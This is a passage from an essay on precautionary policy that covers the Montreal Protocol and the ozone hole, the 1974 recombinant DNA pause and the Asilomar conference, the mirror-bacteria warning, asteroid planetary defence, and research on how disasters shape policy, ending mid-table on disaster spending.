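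Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and governments could not agree on how to respond. At the talks before the Vienna Convention, countries that had banned CFC sprays wanted everyone to do the same. The European Community wanted a limit on CFC production capacity like the one it already had, which left its factories plenty of room to expand. Each side proposed a rule that would have required it to change almost nothing. In March 1985 they settled for a convention on research and information exchange, along with a resolution to keep negotiating and to hold a conference on a binding protocol, if possible in 1987. They therefore set the target year for the Montreal conference two months before anyone published a paper on the ozone hole.

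### What NASA did with the low readings

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their Halley Bay station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. Scientists had expected losses of about 1 percent a decade, starting at much higher altitudes. They had missed the role of polar clouds, whose ice particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns in spring.

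The American satellite Nimbus-7 had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, but NASA was not the first to find the hole. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two NASA scientists who worked on the data, reject the popular explanation that NASA had told its computers to ignore readings outside the expected range. That explanation appears in the Lawrence Hall of Science's teaching text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, and Benedick repeated it to the Senate.

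The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, as possible errors because no reliable instrument had ever recorded a value that low, but it kept them. NASA was processing its data about nine months late, so the team reached the October 1983 readings in the middle of 1984, when they noticed a sudden rise in the number of flags. They compared the readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units. According to a letter from McPeters in The IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), the station's figure was wrong because its operators had measured the wrong wavelengths. He traces the myth that the software discarded the low readings to a television interview with a NASA colleague who had not worked on the processing.

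In October 1984, new data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite readings. In December the team offered a paper on the readings for a conference in Prague the following August, but Farman's group published first. Farman criticized the team in an oral history quoted by a commenter on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017), saying that the software had flagged about 70 percent of the October data while "no-one was looking at it". The Prague paper shows that the team was examining the data by December 1984.

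Poor communication did more harm than the software. Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments. Staff at Halley Bay did not send their data to the international archive where NASA looked for comparisons. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported low values from another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people noticed. Together these failures delayed the discovery by perhaps a year, which made little difference to the treaty.

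### Whether the hole broke the resistance

IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that when scientists discovered the ozone hole, "the world was struck with fear" and its leaders acted. The timing gives some support to the idea that shock drove them to act. Eleven years of warnings had produced an international agreement without any cuts, but little more than two years after the hole became known, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Rowland had also given the New York Times a satellite map of the hole, which it published in November 1985. Images like this could alarm people who would never read scientific papers.

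Benedick argued that the treaty was precautionary and "not a response to harmful developments or events", because most scientists at the time of the talks regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. His account has some bias, since it makes his own treaty look farsighted, but the scientific record supports him here. In late 1985 the chlorine theory still had two credible alternatives. Unusual winds might have lifted ozone-poor air from below, or the solar cycle might have changed the chemistry. An aircraft expedition settled the question only in the southern spring of 1987, and its first results came out about two weeks after the treaty was signed.

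The negotiators also relied on models that could not reproduce the hole. The cuts would probably have been larger if the hole had directly determined their size. The European Community's members had read the same news about the hole, but the Community kept opposing strong controls well into the talks. Benedick says that the British government stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the hole, and that its motive was political. He was not a neutral source, since he was negotiating against that government.

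The hole may still have influenced the protocol, even though its cause was unproven. An official in 1986 who thought the three explanations equally likely would have seen a one in three chance that CFCs had already destroyed much of the spring ozone over a continent, at a time when the models predicted almost no loss. That is a good reason to pay for prevention sooner, even without proof. Benedick himself called the hole "alarming". Bhartia and McPeters write that it "arguably" did not directly influence the signing, but that it greatly helped the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out that followed.

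The hole was therefore not necessary for the spray-can bans or the decision to negotiate. It probably made the 1987 cuts larger or easier to agree on, but nobody can say how much, because many other things changed between Vienna and Montreal.

### Lawsuits, substitutes and skin cancer

One of these changes began in 1984, when an American environmental group sued the EPA to make it use its powers under the 1977 law. The agency agreed to a timetable for deciding whether to regulate CFCs. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) credits the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with the petition that forced the agency to act long before the science was certain. American companies now had to worry that their government would restrict them while their European competitors went on selling CFCs, whereas a treaty would at least bind everyone.

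In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 American producers and users, accepted the need for international controls. Benedick attributes the change to the growing scientific consensus, including a review by about 150 scientists that NASA and others had launched in 1984. The ozone hole may have helped too, but European producers knew about it and did not change their position. The threat of regulation in the United States explains this difference better. American industry's change of position fits Falkner's (2005) argument that business support for regulation is a key ingredient of effective environmental treaties.

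DuPont, the largest producer, did not already have profitable substitutes when the treaty was signed, although some accounts say it did. It had studied possible substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could produce them within about five years if customers would pay more. According to Benedick, the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and companies raced to develop substitutes after the signing. Knowing that substitutes were possible made the treaty easier to accept, and the treaty then gave companies a reason to develop them. Some users moved faster than the chemical industry. The telephone company AT&T, for example, helped develop a citrus-based cleaner for circuit boards.

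The United States also expected to gain far more than it would pay. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Unlike the governments in the ten-country example, it therefore had a reason to act alone. The EPA's figures depended on uncertain models and on the value it put on a life, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the estimated benefits were ten times too high. The president's economic advisers had reached a similar conclusion before the signing.

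Skin cancer also made a remote chemical problem personal. Late in the talks, opponents of the treaty inside the Reagan administration claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Ridicule of this claim helped defeat them, and Reagan confirmed that he wanted strong controls. He had had skin cancers removed from his nose, though nobody has shown that this influenced him. Fear of skin cancer can't explain why the United States and Britain disagreed, since pale people burn just as easily in both. Countries where fewer people were at risk were less interested, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

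### A treaty that could grow

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required fairly little. Rich countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 percent by 1993 and 50 percent by the end of the 1990s. They would also freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Poorer countries had ten more years. Even if everyone complied, chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising, so the treaty was not enough to protect the ozone layer fully.

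But the treaty made it easy to do more. Expert panels would regularly review the evidence, and a large enough majority could tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered without each country having to ratify the change. Opponents could accept the first cuts while hoping the science would prove reassuring. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, the kind of incentive Barrett and Dannenberg recommended after their threshold experiments.

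In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over North America, Europe and other heavily populated regions, as well as over Antarctica. Earlier that month DuPont had told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, which persuaded China and India to join. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996.

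Evidence of damage clearly influenced the phase-out, much more than it had the first cuts, but governments already had a treaty they could tighten. The two Chernobyl conventions took only five months to negotiate, but they required little of governments. An ozone treaty started from nothing in 1988 would have required a whole industry to close, and might have taken years. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* quotes the political scientist Peter Haas as saying that the treaty responded "fairly quickly to a newly uncovered problem". The treaty came a little over two years after the hole was reported, but thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

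The delay could have done much more harm. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled, from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than 2, without visible effect before the hole appeared. Nobody had known there was a threshold, let alone where it was.

### The recovery

Countries have mostly kept their promises. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government tightened enforcement. Since peaking around 2000, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has dropped by about a third relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

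The size of the ozone hole in a single year shows little about the recovery, because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, an unusually strong ring of polar winds helped produce the largest hole in a decade, which covered 27 million square kilometres at its peak, more than the area of North America. NASA researcher Paul Newman said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 3 to 5 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). To separate the treaty's effect from the weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared ozone changes across heights and months with the pattern that models predict from falling chlorine. They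 found a match that natural variation was very unlikely to produce.

In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to last until the 2070s, The Pulse of NH reports. The two organizations have published the executive summary of their next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

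The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that emissions from this use are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade. Governments could end the exemption under the existing treaty, but they would have to persuade companies to give up uses that it has always allowed.

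## Recombinant DNA, mirror bacteria and asteroids: action before any disaster

When governments agreed to cut CFCs, a hole had already opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica, though nobody had proved the cause. In three other cases, people acted without evidence of damage. In 1974, biologists stopped some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Fifty years later, researchers asked their colleagues never to create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Since the 1990s, astronomers have been searching for asteroids that could hit the Earth, although there is no confirmed case of an asteroid killing anyone.

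### The pause of 1974

By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. They usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, but he put off the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object.

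The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* traces the wider pause to a scientific meeting in June 1973. Two participants wrote a letter about the possible dangers, and the US National Academy of Sciences responded by asking Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

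Berg and colleagues admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause might end some worthwhile research. Four of the eleven signatories had done experiments that the letter cited as examples of the new technique, so they would share the sacrifice they were asking for. Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA. Biologists did remember one scare over polio vaccine. Until 1963, millions of people had received vaccine contaminated with the monkey virus that Berg later planned to use, though it apparently did them no harm.

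### Matching the precautions to the risk

The pause lasted about seven months, and Berg later said that every laboratory had observed it. It ended with a meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, count 155 participants, including 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 journalists. On the last day, participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by a show of hands.

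An overwhelming majority at the Asilomar conference wanted most recombinant DNA research to resume under suitable precautions. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match each experiment's estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions, added to those for lower risks |
|---|---|
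| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and weakened bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers, and treatment of air and waste |

The most original precaution was to use bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, so they would be unlikely to cause trouble if they escaped through a spill or leak. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it would not find in the human gut. The participants also thought that a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, were too risky to do with the methods they had.

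Berg and colleagues wanted the rules to be strictest at first and to change as scientists learned more. They said that many of the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". In June 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines, which prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of physical and biological containment.

### Why biologists complied

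In 1974 only a few laboratories had the enzymes, plasmids and skill for recombinant DNA work, and their leaders mostly knew each other. Stanley Cohen, who had made one of the most useful plasmids, asked laboratories that wanted it to promise not to use it for the riskiest experiments.

Most American researchers also depended on NIH for money. Suppose a laboratory could gain the equivalent of $100,000 by breaking the rules but might lose a $500,000 grant. It would have no reason to cheat if the chance of losing the grant were more than 20 percent. That chance was probably high, because an academic biologist gains little from an experiment without publishing it, and publishing would reveal the violation. By contrast, the physicists who tried to keep fission secret in 1939 had to persuade people not to publish.

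The prospect of profit made it harder to comply with NIH's rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. The rules did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them.

### Criticisms of Asilomar

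The organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Ethical and legal questions shared one of the five subject areas. The scientists in charge of the sessions chose many of the participants, and most of the rest were doing or planning the research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private. Berg and colleagues defend the limited attendance as a way to get frank discussion, but report that the participants never discussed a section of the draft on monitoring compliance in the United States.

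Some critics, including the historian Susan Wright, argue that the scientists wanted to regulate themselves before someone else did. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be sued if anyone got hurt. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some experiments at Harvard and MIT. Congress considered several bills in 1977, but many biologists lobbied against them and none passed. Self-interest may explain part of the scientists' behaviour, but they still acted before anyone had been harmed. Fear of a law can make people act early, as fear of a failed audit did with the Y2K bug.

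Other critics complain that the scientists did too much. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but argued at Asilomar for ending the pause, and later called the whole affair a mistake. Later evidence mostly supported his view of the danger. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not infect mice, although tiny amounts of the virus itself did. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1979, and the vast amount of recombinant research since then has caused no known epidemic.

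Scientists working on tumour viruses lost several years because of a danger that was probably very small. But in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that could show this, and a seven-month pause was a small loss compared with even a slight chance of spreading a new disease. The biologists also avoided the worst of the preparedness paradox by testing the hazard and gradually removing the precautions, so they did not have to guess whether the precautions or luck had kept people safe.

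### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. Mirror molecules interest drug companies because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already make some of them, but nobody can make a mirror cell.

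In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a broad discussion of whether anyone should try to create mirror organisms (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). They believed that nobody should unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Her co-authors included Craig Venter, who had led the creation of a bacterium with a synthetic genome, and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak.

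Immune systems largely recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, as do many natural enemies of bacteria, so mirror bacteria might escape the defences that keep ordinary bacteria under control. According to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, a 300-page technical report that accompanied the article claims that mirror bacteria could spread around the world, kill people and drive some plants and animals to extinction. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so all of this is inferred from ordinary biology.

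*The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years for the creation of mirror life, and quotes Szostak as saying it is "probably quite some ways" off. The warning therefore came unusually early. Heeding it also required less than heeding the 1974 letter, since most of the people it addressed had no plans to make a mirror cell.

Scientists have since held several meetings on how to put the warning into practice. In February 2025, at a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original Asilomar conference, a group of participants urged their colleagues not to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium the same year, but neither statement is binding.

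Hardly anyone argues that a laboratory should make mirror bacteria. The main dispute is over how much related research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a Chinese scientist whose laboratory makes mirror versions of biological molecules, has argued that a mirror cell is a remote prospect and that limits imposed now could block useful medicine. Supporters of the warning also want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, but some of the tools that would help to make mirror drugs would also bring a mirror cell closer. Limiting those tools would hinder useful research more than a ban on the cell itself, and the scientists who use them would have good reason to object. Critics also doubt that mirror bacteria could find enough to eat among ordinary nutrients. If they are right, a ban on creating mirror bacteria would be unnecessary but would do very little harm.

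### How astronomers came to worry about asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported finding far more iridium than they expected in a thin layer of clay from about the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to darken the sky. Around 1990 geologists identified a huge crater of the right age in Mexico, which convinced most of the remaining doubters.

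Asteroids that large hit the Earth too rarely to be the main concern. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, his testimony to Congress, Morrison (2002) estimated that an asteroid between 1 and 2 kilometres wide could ruin harvests around the world. He put each person's risk of dying in an impact at about one in a million per year. With about 290 million Americans at the time, this implies an average of about 290 American deaths a year, nearly all from very rare impacts that would each kill an enormous number of people.

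More than a decade earlier, Congress had asked NASA to study the problem. In 1989 an asteroid about 300 metres wide had passed the Earth at almost twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. This may have helped prompt the request, but it frightened few people. The House science committee thought an impact extremely unlikely but so destructive that preparing for one was "only prudent". NASA's report, Morrison (1992), proposed an international search called the Spaceguard Survey. NASA estimated that the survey could find nearly all the large asteroids in about 25 years, which would otherwise take several centuries.

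The plan was to build six new telescopes for about $50 million and run the survey for $10 to $15 million a year. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro supported refining estimates of the hazard because it was "so cheap" compared with many other things people do. They were much less keen on developing technology to deflect asteroids, because someone could also use it to push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. Congress did not pay for the six telescopes.

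### Whether Jupiter was a crisis without victims

In July 1994 more than twenty pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and some left dark marks as large as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the impacts, so people worldwide were watching. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide within ten years. In *NASA's NEAR-EARTH OBJECT (NEO) OBSERVATIONS PROGRAM*, the NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast write that the impacts gave "significant impetus" to what became the search programme. Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025) also dates the start of formal planetary defence to the comet.

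The impacts were sudden and widely noticed, but they threatened nobody on Earth, so they were not a crisis in the sense used here. They were closer to a warning shot, because they made a larger danger credible to people who had thought it absurd. Morrison recalled that in 1993 hardly anybody outside the House committee had supported doing something about asteroids.

The impacts on Jupiter were also weak evidence about the risk to Earth. Jupiter's gravity pulls in far more comets, and astronomers already knew from craters that large impacts happen. Those who had read the 1992 report had little reason to change their estimates. Congress had asked for the study and NASA had designed a survey before anyone discovered the comet, so the first steps did not depend on it. The impacts probably helped turn the survey into an official goal, but NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search in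 the early 2000s, much less than the 1992 plan required.

### Where the money came from

NASA reached the 1998 goal at the end of 2010, two years late. It mostly used refitted old telescopes. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90 percent of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but did not fund it. An asteroid of that size could destroy a city or a larger region, but would not threaten civilisation.

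| Size of asteroid | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 kilometre | 874 | 50 | about 95 percent |
| Over 140 metres, including the larger ones | 11,373 | 14,000 | about 45 percent |

Astronomers have found 45 percent of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres wide, up from 24 percent in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). They have found well under 1 percent of the millions of objects around 20 metres wide. By November 2025 they knew of 40,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, according to ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025).

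In February 2013 one of these small objects, an asteroid 18 metres wide, exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave broke windows across the city and injured more than 1,000 people, the only time a modern impact has hurt many people. NASA's spending on asteroids doubled the following year, but the White House had already finalised its request for the increase before the explosion, according to Dreier (2019) in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

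| Fiscal year | Spending on planetary defence | New purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.3 million | None |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Finding asteroids that astronauts could visit |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Finding a small asteroid to move into orbit around the Moon |
| 2017 | $60 million | Early work on DART, a test of deflection |
| 2019 | $157 million | Building DART |

Dreier argues that the money came mainly because asteroids became useful to people with other aims. NASA had cancelled its plan to return to the Moon and needed a destination for astronauts. Later, a laboratory in Maryland had no planetary missions left to build, and Congress began funding DART there before NASA had formally asked for it. The argument is an inference from timing and from NASA's budget documents, which also cited a 2010 scientific report on the danger. Agencies tend to list every argument that might persuade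 Congress, so it is hard to know which one did. But if Dreier is right, planetary defence, much like Rodrik's tariff cut, advanced as part of a package that people wanted for other reasons.

The programme has lasted, and The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* puts its budget at about $200 million a year. But the NASA Office of Inspector General found in May 2025 that only one full-time civil servant was overseeing the office that runs it. NASA plans to launch the NEO Surveyor space telescope by June 2028 and expects it to need 10 to 12 years to reach the 140-metre goal, which would be about twenty years after the deadline Congress set.

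### Deflection and the scare of 2025

In September 2022 NASA crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour and changed its speed by roughly 2.7 millimetres per second. Over ten years, that change in speed would move an asteroid travelling in a straight line about 850 kilometres. For an asteroid orbiting the Sun, the shift can be about three times as large, because the push also changes how long each orbit takes. Even then, moving an asteroid of this size by the radius of the Earth, about 6,400 kilometres, would take some 25 years. Governments therefore have to find an asteroid decades ahead to deflect it with a small push. They also need a spacecraft, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that NASA has none ready.

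An asteroid called 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, tested the warning system soon afterwards. Since 2017, NASA's rules had required it to alert the rest of the government if an object more than 10 metres wide had at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. In January 2025, the estimated chance of an impact in December 2032 passed 1 percent. It rose to about 3 percent in February, then fell to almost zero within days.

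This pattern is normal, though it can look like incompetence. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 Earth diameters long, with the Earth on it. The chance of a hit is 1 percent. Better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth diameters, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. More observations shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to zero. Most asteroids that will miss the Earth but are briefly hard to rule out go through something like this.

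ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 to also rule out the remaining 4 percent chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon. Because NASA had set its threshold in advance, officials didn't have to decide during a scare whether to tell anyone. Astronomers have found about 95 percent of the asteroids over a kilometre wide, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so worrying less about them than in 1990 isn't complacent.

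### When experts restrain their own field

In all three cases, experts could describe specifically how the harm would happen, prevention was cheap, and nobody powerful stood to lose much. Few people had to cooperate. Only a handful of laboratories could do the recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and even fewer could work towards a mirror cell today. NASA-funded surveys have made more than 98 percent of all discoveries of near-Earth asteroids, so the search did not depend on other countries. It cost $4 million a year, and asteroid impacts were estimated to kill an average of 290 Americans a year, so the United States had good reason to pay alone even if the search had only a small chance of preventing those deaths.

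AI Impacts, a research group looking for precedents for work on risks from AI, listed six features that might make early action harder: the danger is new, leading scientists are not very concerned, the prediction is complicated, the remedy is useless for anything else, people get little feedback on whether their efforts are working, and they must act at least fifteen years ahead. Asteroids have few of these features, since the prediction relies on well-understood physics and the search also helps science. The biologists at Asilomar could test their fears within a few years. Mirror bacteria are a harder case because the danger is new and may be decades away. But many leading scientists are concerned, which matters even more when the scientists who understand the danger are also the people who would have to stop their work.

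Agreement among leading scientists may still not be enough to stop an experiment. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. Most of his colleagues condemned him and a court sent him to prison, but the children had already been born.

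A single violation matters more if the organism it produces can spread. Suppose each laboratory able to make a dangerous organism has a 1 percent chance per year of doing so. With two such laboratories, the chance that neither does so in thirty years is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. With twenty, the chance that none does is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. Voluntary restraint is therefore most likely to succeed while few laboratories can do the work, which is also when the danger seems most remote.

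## What comparisons across many crises show

Famous cases such as Chernobyl and the ozone hole can't show how often crises lead to action. A fairer method is to collect as many examples as possible of one type of event, including those that changed nothing, and see what followed. Researchers have done this fairly well for natural disasters and economic crises, and less well for warnings and treaties.

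### Which disasters change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He called sudden, harmful events "potential" focusing events because they might not draw any attention. He measured attention through news coverage and testimony to Congress, and tried to explain it by the damage and deaths, the size of the affected area, the number of groups that joined the debate, and whether those groups supported or attacked existing policy.

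The Exxon Valdez oil spill is the clearest case of a disaster leading to a new law. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over a law on cleaning up oil spills when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed one in August 1990. Television viewers could see the oil on the birds and beaches, there was a company to blame, and environmental groups made good use of both. Birkland found that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident produced less concrete results, because it left no visible damage and the two sides in the nuclear debate were already entrenched. This may understate the accident's influence, since the nuclear regulator and the power companies changed a great deal without waiting for Congress.

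Earthquakes changed policy much more often than hurricanes did. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a set of lecture slides by Birkland (2005), lists sixteen laws, programmes and studies from 1933 to 1994 alongside the earthquakes that prompted them. For example, California required stronger school buildings after an earthquake wrecked schools in Long Beach in 1933. It even passed laws in response to the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, so people can learn from another country's disaster, although Japan's nuclear industry and most American economists did not. The only hurricane Birkland found with a comparable influence on state policy was Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. But his list includes only earthquakes that led to a law, programme or study, so it can't show how many led to none.

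In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland sorted New York Times stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Only 13 of the 376 stories about hurricanes appeared when there was no current hurricane, whereas 210 of the 345 stories about earthquakes appeared when there was no current earthquake. Many of those 210 discussed future dangers or the science. Testimony in Congress followed a similar pattern. When no particular disaster was under discussion, witnesses on earthquakes mostly discussed the national programme to reduce earthquake damage, while witnesses on hurricanes still discussed relief.

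Birkland gives several reasons for the difference. Seismologists and engineers were a large professional community that pressed for a national earthquake programme, which Congress created in 1977. Hurricanes had no equivalent programme until 2004. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, so people dread it more and have more reason to strengthen buildings in advance, whereas people in a hurricane's path can leave. Voters also accept stronger buildings more readily than bans on building near the beach. These reasons are plausible, but the two hazards differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

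Learning from disasters seems to be uncommon. Birkland, Camilleri and Warnement (2014), in *Idea Emergence Agenda Change, and Learning*, suggest that officials may lack ideas more often than they lack the will to change. Congress could rewrite the rules on aviation security quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it had already debated most of the proposals, following the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, which many people at first suspected was also a bombing. Birkland and colleagues call such earlier events "dress rehearsals". A crisis that seems to change nothing may therefore make change easier after the next one, and matching each law to the latest disaster would overlook this effect.

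### How lessons were lost before Hurricane Katrina

Governments can also unlearn lessons about preventing disasters. In the 1990s James Lee Witt, head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), promoted mitigation, which means acting before a disaster to reduce the damage, for example by strengthening buildings or moving them off floodplains. In 1997 FEMA started Project Impact, which brought local governments and businesses together to do this. Mitigation was still a small part of disaster policy. Birkland reports that from 1988 to mid-1996 the main federal grants for it came to less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. By law, communities could get these grants only after they had suffered a disaster.

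The Bush administration ended Project Impact in 2001, arguing that it was ineffective. Few disasters had tested the programme, so its supporters could not prove that it worked. Their best example was an earthquake near Olympia, Washington, in February 2001, which did little damage in Seattle, where the programme had been very active. Nobody could say how much damage there would have been without it, which is an example of the preparedness paradox. The programme was also easy to cancel because Witt, not Congress, had created it.

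The September 11 attacks then drew attention away from natural disasters. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that the attacks exposed failures of intelligence and border control but few serious faults in emergency management, since the response in New York and at the Pentagon had been reasonably good. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and took away its preparedness work. Grants for local governments favoured equipment for dealing with terrorist attacks.

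In July 2004 officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina flooded the city in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. Birkland admits that a storm of that size might have overwhelmed even Witt's FEMA, and that the city government failed to carry out its own emergency plan. He clearly prefers Witt to his successors, but the order of events supports his main point that the agency was declining before the storm. In 2006 Congress returned preparedness work to FEMA.

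### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins them no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this with data on disasters, federal spending and votes in more than 3,000 American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with its own record in other elections, adjusting for national swings and for the damage the county had suffered.

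On average, doubling a county's disaster relief raised the vote share of the president's party there by about half a percentage point. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control or planning for earthquakes, had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal spending over the period was roughly what one would expect if politicians knew that voters reward relief more than preparedness.

| Election | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness for each dollar of relief |
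|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
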